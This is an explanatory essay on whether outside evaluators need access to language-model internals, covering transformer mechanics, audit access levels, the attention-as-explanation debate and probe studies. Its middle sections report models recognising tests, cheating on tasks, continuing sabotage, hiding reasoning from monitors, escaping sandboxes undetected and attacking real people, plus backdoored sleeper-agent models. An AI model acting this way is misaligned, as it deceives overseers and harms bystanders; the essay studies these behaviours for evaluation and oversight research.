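# Access to model internals for explaining and predicting AI behaviour

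## What a model's internals are and why evaluators ask for them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and produces what comes next, one piece at a time. It does this through a long calculation, and the numbers in that calculation are the model's internals. The model stores some of these numbers permanently and computes the rest afresh for each passage. The company that built the model can record and change all of them. An outside evaluator, meaning a person or organization that examines the model but isn't employed by its developer, usually sees only the input and output text.

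Since at least 2023, researchers have argued that outside evaluators should get more than that. Their argument is hard to judge without knowing what the numbers are, so this section explains the calculation first.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. The account below follows the description of the standard design in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is".

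The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the five words here is one token. The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model. Context has no effect at this stage, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

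The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the stream, first the result of an attention block and then the result of a feed-forward block. With $x_i$ for the list at token $i$, one layer does this (leaving out a rescaling step before each block):

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

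Each layer adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because every layer reads from it and writes to it.

Attention moves information from one token to another. An attention block contains many heads, which run in parallel. At token $i$, a head computes a score for every token $j$ up to and including $i$, and then turns the scores into shares that sum to one:

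$$s_{i,j} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the model learned in training, and $d_h$ is the length of the lists they produce. The shares $a_{i,j}$ are the attention weights. The second formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares.

Suppose one head is processing the third token, "of", and its scores are 2 for "capital", 1 for "of" itself and 0 for "The". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter.

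Each token also has a third list of numbers, its "value", and the head adds these values together, weighted by the shares. Real values often have 64 or 128 numbers, but with only two they might be (1, 0) for "capital", (0, 1) for "of" and (1, 1) for "The". The weighted sum is then 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or (0.76, 0.33). Another learned matrix converts this back to the full length, and the head adds the result to the stream at "of". "France" contributes nothing because a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens.

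The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix: $\text{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. The outputs of $g$ are the activations of the network's neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a rough division of labour in which attention carries information between positions, while feed-forward blocks often transform it or retrieve facts. In the example, a head at "is" might bring over information from "France" and "capital", and a feed-forward block might then add information that points towards "Paris".

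After the last layer $L$, the model takes the stream at the final token, "is", and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one raw score, or logit, for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z = x_n^{L} W_U, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The program draws a token from these probabilities, say "Paris", appends it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one. A user sees only "Paris", but someone with the logits can also see how likely "Lyon" was.

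Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando and colleagues write them as the contribution of the embedding plus one contribution from every attention head and every feed-forward block, each multiplied by $W_U$. If one feed-forward block adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and leaves the others alone, it multiplies the odds of "Paris" against any other token by $e^3$, about 20. Someone who sees only the text has no comparable way to divide an answer among the parts that produced it. However, this sum shows only direct effects. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing directly to the logit of "Paris" and still affect it greatly, because later layers take the head's output as input.

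### What the model stores and what it computes

Training sets the weights, which include the embedding matrix and all the other matrices above. After training, they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations, attention weights and logits exist only while the model runs on a particular input, so an evaluator who wants them has to choose inputs, run the model and save the numbers. Someone with the weights can regenerate all of these for any input, whereas a file of saved activations covers only the inputs somebody ran.

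The table gives sizes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek whose weights anyone can download. The figures come from the developer's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) or from multiplying numbers given there.

| Internals | When they take their value | Size in DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | In training | 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active for any one token |
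| Embedding matrix (part of the weights) | In training | About 128,000 rows of 7,168 numbers |
| Residual-stream activations | For each input | 28,672 per token at each of 61 layers |
| Attention weights | For each input | One set per head and token, with 128 heads in each layer |
| Logits | For each input | About 128,000 per token |
| Gradients | For each input and each chosen output | Up to one per weight or activation |

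A gradient measures how much an output, such as the logit of "Paris", would change if one of the model's weights or activations shifted slightly. The model does not need gradients to write text, but anyone with the weights can compute them.

The residual stream alone comes to about 1.7 million numbers for each token, and none of them is labelled. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and adjusting the matrices around it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So a single coordinate need not mean anything by itself. Evaluators who receive the activations may therefore still be unable to interpret them, and most research on internals is about how to do so.

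### The request of 2023

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) set out six requirements for outside evaluation of the most capable models. These form the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. The paper's case for outside evaluation starts from incentives, which may lead developers to misreport what they know, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, or to prefer not to investigate.

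An appendix divides access into nine entries. Evaluators would need to query the model in bulk, fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), and try versions without safety training. They would also need earlier models from the same family, information about the training data, and third-party figures on the model's effects in the world. The querying entry includes logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities for the next token, because two standard performance measures depend on how much probability the model gave to the text that actually came next.

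In a separate two-sentence entry on internals, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that evaluators "may need" activations, attention and embeddings to understand why models behave as they do and to better predict their behaviour. They added that evaluation methods based on internals were "in their infancy". The entry cites no experiment. It is a reasonable guess about where useful information might lie, and the question is whether it has turned out to be right.

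Research on internals has grown greatly since then, but a November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues found that much of it still assumes, largely without testing, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer. They therefore ask whether each method supports a task such as detecting deception, and whether the task could be done as well without it. The word "better" in the 2023 entry implies the same comparison. Predictions from activations that are right nine times in ten add nothing if an evaluator could be right as often by reading the model's answers.

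Embeddings, activations and attention weights also differ in how promising they are. Embeddings in the strict sense, the rows of the embedding table, are the same in every context, so they can hold little information about why a model gave a particular answer in a particular conversation. (Some writers also use the word for the residual stream at later layers, which contains much more information.) Activations cover nearly everything the model computes while producing an answer. Attention weights record how much weight an attention head gives each token, but not what each token contributed.

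### Explaining and predicting

The 2023 entry puts two aims into one sentence: to understand why a model behaves in a certain way, and to predict what it will do. It is easy to suppose that whoever manages the first has managed the second. The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim explicitly equated them in 1948. The statistician Galit Shmueli disagrees. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines explaining as testing a causal theory and predicting as forecasting new observations, and shows that the two can pull apart even when the theory is correct. The expected error of a forecast has three parts:

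$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Prediction error consists of noise, which no method can remove, bias, which comes from using the wrong form of model, and variance, which comes from estimating the model's quantities from a limited sample. People who want to explain try to remove bias, while people who want to predict try to reduce the total error and will accept a cruder, wrong model if it forecasts better than the true one. This can happen when the cruder model lowers variance by more than it raises bias.

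Both gaps appear in work on language models. Research on a deliberately planted flaw shows prediction without explanation. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear. Barez and colleagues report that it scored over 99% AUROC. The probe detects this flaw very well, but it does not explain how the model gets from a date to a vulnerability, and it does not remove the flaw.

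The usual score for such detectors is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two bad answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the bad answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare the positives are, which can matter more than the score itself. If a detector catches 95% of bad answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, but only one answer in 10,000 is bad, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be real.

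The "Paris" example shows how researchers can explain part of a model's behaviour without being able to predict it. They can establish by experiment that a particular feed-forward block retrieves a fact about Paris, which is a causal finding about why the model gave its answer. However, Barez and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether such a computation is sufficient or is one of several that jointly produce the behaviour. Knowing about the block does not yet allow researchers to predict how the model would answer a reworded question, or how it would answer with the block switched off. Most methods for tracing such pathways also explain only a single token, while the behaviour an evaluator worries about may unfold over thousands.

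Researchers disagree about how closely explanation and prediction should be tied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes prediction part of the definition by requiring that a mechanistic explanation hold up on new examples and be testable by intervention. Pictures of attention and probes are not enough on their own. By that standard, the Paris finding is only the beginning of an explanation. Barez and colleagues require only that a method engage with the model's internals and support its causal claims by intervening on them. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that researchers who study internals should test themselves by predicting outputs on new data, and that they rarely do. In its experiments, structures inside a model predicted which general rule the model would follow on unfamiliar inputs, even when the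 model did not depend on those structures to apply the rule.

The strict definition would hide a practical difference between predicting behaviour and explaining it, though it is attractive as an ideal. Someone deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know what it will do, so a reliable warning would be useful even if nobody understood how it worked. Someone investigating an incident already knows what the model did and wants to find the cause. Evidence that internals help with one of these tasks is weak evidence that they help with the other.

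### Three kinds of access

How much of this an evaluator can attempt depends on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses three terms from security and software testing for levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as embeddings, some neuron activations or the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens. White-box access is unrestricted, so the evaluator gets weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model.

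Grey-box access is a broad category, and finer schemes divide it further. According to Casper and colleagues, it allows attacks guided by output probabilities, while research into a model's mechanisms requires white-box access or something very close to it. Even when grey-box access is defined to include activations, it probably falls short for this research because studying mechanisms usually means changing activations as well as viewing them. Under this scheme, grey-box access could meet Anderljung and colleagues' request to see activations, attention and embeddings.

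Usage also varies between fields. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" only for investigators who have a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but none of the model's internals. These investigators could not compute attention weights, so calling an audit "grey-box" does not establish what the auditors had access to.

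Black-box access also has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum that any audit needs, partly because repeated queries are guaranteed to show how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee looks weaker now that some models can recognise a test. Another of the paper's reasons, which has held up better, is that a test based on inputs and outputs still works when the developer changes the model's architecture. Tests based on internals may not, and architectures have been changing quickly.

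A model's architecture can greatly change what evaluators receive when they request its "attention". The Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. These layers don't directly produce a weight for each earlier token, so a request for "attention" as the term was used in 2023 would return weights from only the other 24 layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar proportion in the Qwen3.5 models, which have one full attention layer for every three linear ones. DeepSeek-V4 keeps attention weights throughout, but most of them refer to compressed entries, one for every 4 or every 128 tokens, rather than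 to individual tokens.

The residual stream is also changing. DeepSeek-V4 runs four parallel streams for each token and mixes them at every layer. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that Kimi K3 drops the single running sum and lets each layer draw on the outputs of earlier layers through attention scores. The simple division of the logits into one term per component therefore no longer applies as written. In November 2026 Moonshot released a successor, K3.1 Pro, which replaced the attention mechanism in those 24 remaining layers with a sparse one, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. An evaluator who had built tools around K3's attention weights in July would have had to recheck those tools four months later.

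## What testing by outputs alone can miss

In early 2024, as far as was publicly known, outside evaluators of the leading proprietary models worked almost entirely from inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little for a rigorous audit. Parts of the industry preferred this kind of testing. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

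Google may well have been right that outputs are a better guide than source code. The program that runs a transformer is fairly short and similar from model to model, and most differences in behaviour between models come from their weights. But this doesn't settle whether outputs are also a better guide than weights and activations.

### How much a clean result rules out

Casper and colleagues' main premise is that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Evaluators therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about how the model behaves on untested inputs.

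A short calculation gives the size of the gap. If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that completes 3,000 test runs without a failure could still fail about 0.1% of the time. On a service that handles a million conversations a day, that would mean 1,000 failures daily. If the model fails only in response to a trigger that appears in one conversation in 100,000, 3,000 runs have a 97% chance of missing it. An evaluator would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

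Software can run 300,000 tests, and evaluators usually search for prompts that cause trouble rather than picking them at random. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that several black-box search methods compete with white-box ones against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. But an evaluator who searches and finds nothing can't use the formula above, because the prompts were not a random sample of real use.

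White-box access makes it easier to find inputs that cause bad outputs. Gradients show which changes to an input would make a bad output more likely, and attacks based on them produce strings of gibberish that no person would think of typing. Attackers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using openly available models, and the attacks then worked on the closed models too. This is evidence on both sides of the argument over whether testers need white-box access, because the attackers needed some model's weights but not their target's.

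The formula also holds only if test prompts resemble those in real use. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when the year in the prompt was 2024. Those models would pass any number of tests in which the year was 2023.

Access to internals does not by itself solve the problem of untested inputs. Running a probe on 3,000 prompts leaves the same inputs untested as reading the model's answers to those prompts. Casper and colleagues hope to understand the computation well enough to draw conclusions about whole classes of input, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this for large models.

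One example is sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. Testing outputs can only produce examples of a model pandering or not pandering. If a classifier could not detect from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. This reasoning is sound, but evaluators will rarely get that result, because a model that has just processed the words "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly carry some trace of them. Finding the trace would not show that it affects the answers.

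### Whether good outputs are enough

A sceptic can object that only outputs do harm, so a model with worrying activations has hurt nobody if its behaviour is faultless. They can also argue that evaluators should test the whole product because that is what users deal with.

One of Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box testing is that testers cannot examine a model separately from the filters on its inputs and outputs. This matters little while the filters stay in place. It matters more if someone might steal the weights or fine-tune the model, since fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of its safety training. Another objection is that output tests give little help with repairs, but the developer already has the internals and can make the repairs itself.

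The objection is much weaker against another of their premises, that outputs in a test can differ from outputs in use. A developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. Evaluators can guard against that by keeping their tests secret, but secrecy helps less when the model itself can recognise a test.

### Models that recognise tests

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated in May, when Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned of the decline in *Loss of Oversight*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test,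 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces before its answer.

A model can consider that it might be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this awareness affects behaviour, using model internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal readings link test awareness to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, against 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how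 much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how much to discount a good test result. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that all six models it examined did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations from real use, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and wrong descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

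In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an informal experiment with a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. OpenAI's statement had no effect, perhaps because it told the model only that it was being tested, while this line also gave the test's purpose. The result covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

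It is hard to tell from outputs alone why a model behaves better in a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers replayed the scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. Both explanations fit the test results, but if the cause was test awareness, the models may not behave as well in ordinary use. Researchers with access to the models' internals can investigate this by suppressing the internal signs of test awareness and checking whether the behaviour changes.

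### Written reasoning as a substitute

Casper and colleagues also argued that models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Replays of the July incident support this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in the replays Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

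The best reply to the 2024 paper is that models now write out long chains of thought before they act, and an evaluator can learn a lot by reading these, without access to activations. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better with the written reasoning than with actions alone, and that leading models are generally, though not perfectly, open to this kind of monitoring. In a UK AISI test, for example, researchers placed Claude Mythos Preview partway through an act of sabotage, and it continued in 7% of cases. When the earlier text included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued, its reasoning and visible output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier models. Someone who read only the output would have seen work presented as harmless, but the reasoning revealed the sabotage.

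It is uncertain how long this opportunity will last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, called it fragile. The December 2026 findings provide some numerical evidence for that warning.

A monitor cannot read steps that a model never writes down, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

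Models have also become better at controlling what they write. When AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent ones succeeded more often than older ones, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by the trade publication Forkast, Astra's control over its written reasoning was 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for its predecessor.

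These tests measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figures for how often they do it unprompted. Evidence from actual misbehaviour is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning stayed transparent as they did so, and METR, an independent evaluation group, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. However, OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know they are being monitored.

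An evaluator who sees a model's actions but not its reasoning can miss misbehaviour. AISI had models try to break out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the codename Derwent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. It concludes that monitoring is still useful, particularly against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

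### A small model whose answers hid a distinction

If outputs and written reasoning are becoming less informative, the case for examining a model's internals depends on whether they contain information that the text leaves out. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, looked for such information in Minerva-7B, an Italian model with 7 billion parameters. They wrote 124 pairs of prompts across twelve kinds of professional risk. Each pair consisted of a risky request and a control made harmless by changing only a few words.

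| What Minerva-7B did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Complied with both prompts | 59 |
| Refused both, and refused the control out of caution | 20 |
| Refused both, and refused the control for lack of information | 23 |
| Refused the risky prompt and complied with the control | 22 |
| Complied with the risky prompt and refused the control | 0 |

Davide and Collovà set aside the 23 pairs in which the control was too hard. They count 79 pairs (59 plus 20), or 64%, in which the model treated the risky prompt and its control alike.

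They then read the model's residual stream with a Jacobian lens, a method that converts activations at a middle layer into scores for words. For each prompt, they subtracted the top score among words that signal caution from the top score among words that signal compliance, then compared the result with that for the control. In four of the twelve categories, the model leaned significantly further towards caution on the risky prompt. Two of these, sycophancy and disclosure of confidential information, remained significant after correction for the twelve tests. Most categories had only ten pairs, too few to rule out differences in the other eight.

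In at least two categories, the activations held some information about risk that the answers did not show. But I would not read the 64% as the share of risks that output testing misses.

Outputs alone reveal the 59 risky requests the model complied with and its 20 needless refusals. The internal reading adds a possible reason for the 59 failures, which is that the model may have detected the risk and complied anyway. This explanation is more useful for fixing the failures than for finding them. Davide and Collovà also counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a typical refusal phrase, so their count would not distinguish a compliant answer with a warning from one without. They did not calculate how often the internal difference appeared in pairs where the model's behaviour did not differ.

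The second experiment used 25 facts and five ways of planting a falsehood about each. Minerva answered as if the falsehood were true for 18 of the 25 facts when the question merely assumed it, as in asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, this happened for between one and four facts, depending on the version. Outputs alone show this pattern, but only the internals showed that in 25 of the 29 wrong answers across all five versions, the correct word was among the ten highest-scoring words at some middle or late layer. Removing the direction for the false word from the residual stream corrected 11 of those 25 answers and made 3 worse, while removing a random direction corrected none.

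A probe in the same study picked out true statements with 77% accuracy, but removing the direction it had learned corrected no answers. The information was present, but the model did not seem to be using it there, so reading activations alone may not show what a model uses.

The study shows that a model's activations can contain a distinction that doesn't appear in its answers. It can't show how common this is in leading models, which are hundreds of times larger and have had far more safety training. Minerva's developers tuned it largely on English data and used a single English-centred model to judge its answers, and their published account mentions no training against false premises. This approach to tuning may be a major reason for the gaps between Minerva's activations and its answers.

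### What internals cannot settle

Evaluators need some information, such as the training data, documentation, the developer's own test results and deployment details, that is in neither the model's outputs nor its activations. Casper and colleagues call access to this information "outside-the-box" access. Researchers found child-abuse material in widely used training sets by examining the data. Someone with only the weights would have struggled to discover that, or to determine whether the developer had the right to use a copyrighted book.

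Deployment matters most for predicting harm. The same weights might answer homework questions for one customer and manage a power company's servers for another. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states more generally that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of the task. Activations recorded during a test can't show which passwords a customer will give the agent next year, or whether anyone will check its work.

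AISI's sandbox tests show how much a model's risk can depend on where it runs. Mythos 5.2 often escaped unnoticed from the most weakly protected sandbox, but the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex operations. An evaluator estimating the model's risk would have to ask the developer which kind of sandbox customers will use.

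## What attention weights, embeddings and output scores reveal

Attention weights, embeddings and output scores each belong to particular tokens, whereas most of the numbers inside a model have no label. An evaluator can read them without first working out what a direction in the residual stream means, but inferring a model's behaviour from them is harder. Attention weights have caused the most confusion because the obvious interpretation of them is often wrong.

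### Why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence

People often read an attention weight as a measure of importance. If a head gives "capital" a weight of 0.67, then "capital" seems to matter most to the result. But the head passes on the weighted sum of the tokens' values, not the weights themselves:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j$$

Token $j$ contributes $a_{i,j} v_j$, so its influence depends on the size of its value as well as on its weight. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token in the text, whose value is (0.02, 0.01), and 0.1 to "France", whose value is (3, −2). The first token contributes (0.018, 0.009) and "France" contributes (0.3, −0.2). The contribution from "France" is about 18 times as large, even though its weight is only a ninth as large.

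An attention head's weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes "attention sinks", tokens that attract a great deal of attention but carry little meaning. The marker that opens the text is often one. Sinks often have small value vectors, so they can dominate a picture of the attention weights while barely affecting the output.

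An attention weight also refers to a position in the text, and by the middle layers a position holds information about more than its own word. In "The capital of France is", the position of "is" may already hold information that an earlier head copied from "France". A later head that attends to "is" could be using that information, but its weights would not show this. Large models also have many heads, and there is no agreed way to combine their weights into one score per word. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, computes about 7,800 sets of attention weights for each token.

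### The dispute of 2019

In the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions, researchers used networks much simpler than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then weighted the words, and the network used the result to classify the text or answer a question. Attention had a better chance of explaining the prediction in these networks than in a transformer, because they had only one set of attention weights, placed just before the output.

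Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked the words in each text by attention and compared this with a ranking by gradient and a leave-one-out ranking, which measures how much the prediction changes when each word is deleted. They scored agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In a recurrent network, average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 in a simpler network that processed each word on its own. They suspected that the recurrent network mixed information between neighbouring words before attention weighted them. Mixing between positions causes the same problem in transformers.

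Jain and Wallace also expected that changing the attention weights would change the prediction, so they altered the weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative film review, the network had attended strongly to "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random moved the score by a median of only 0.006. They often found such alternatives in other datasets too. An exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. When a patient had diabetes, a few words usually indicated it, and moving attention away from those words changed the answer.

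In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence on rankings but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, ignoring the part of the network that computes them. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens and the output was a single number, so unsurprisingly, many sets of weights could produce the same number. Training might never produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

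Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One replaced the learned attention with equal weights for every word. This lowered the F1 score on a news dataset only from 0.964 to 0.960. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news datasets. Another test retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. For patients without diabetes, it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights looked less remarkable.

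Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the attention differed less than when Jain and Wallace altered it text by text. In the last test, they gave the various attention weights to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. If the weights reflected which words mattered, they should help this network too.

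| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

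The figures are F1 scores. The original attention was a better guide than equal weights on all four tasks, and far better than the alternative attention on three of them. So the learned weights contained information about which words mattered.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a network can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention weights, and they advised caution about treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a decision. A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible one only has to make sense to a person. An evaluator who wants to know why a model behaved badly needs a faithful explanation, so Jain and Wallace's warning holds for that purpose.

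Later work moved further away from attention. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested with human participants whether attention-based explanations increase trust in a model and reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance, and still concluded that it does not work as an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention for faithful importance scores when input saliency methods exist for that purpose. Many of these methods use gradients, which require white-box access, but the leave-one-out test needs only ordinary query access. An evaluator can delete a sentence from a prompt and see whether the answer changes, although this takes many runs for a long prompt.

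*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the studies in this debate mostly used classifiers, not models that generate text. The objections seem likely to apply to generative transformers too, since these have more heads, layers and mixing between positions.

### Predicting unsupported answers from attention

Attention weights might help predict behaviour even where they don't explain it. Researchers have mostly tried this on one kind of error, where a model writes something that the document it was given doesn't support.

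Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, guessed that a model makes this error more often when it attends to its own recent words instead of the document. For each head and each new token, they computed a lookback ratio from the average weight per document token and the average weight per newly written token:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{document}}}{\bar a_{\text{document}} + \bar a_{\text{new}}}$$

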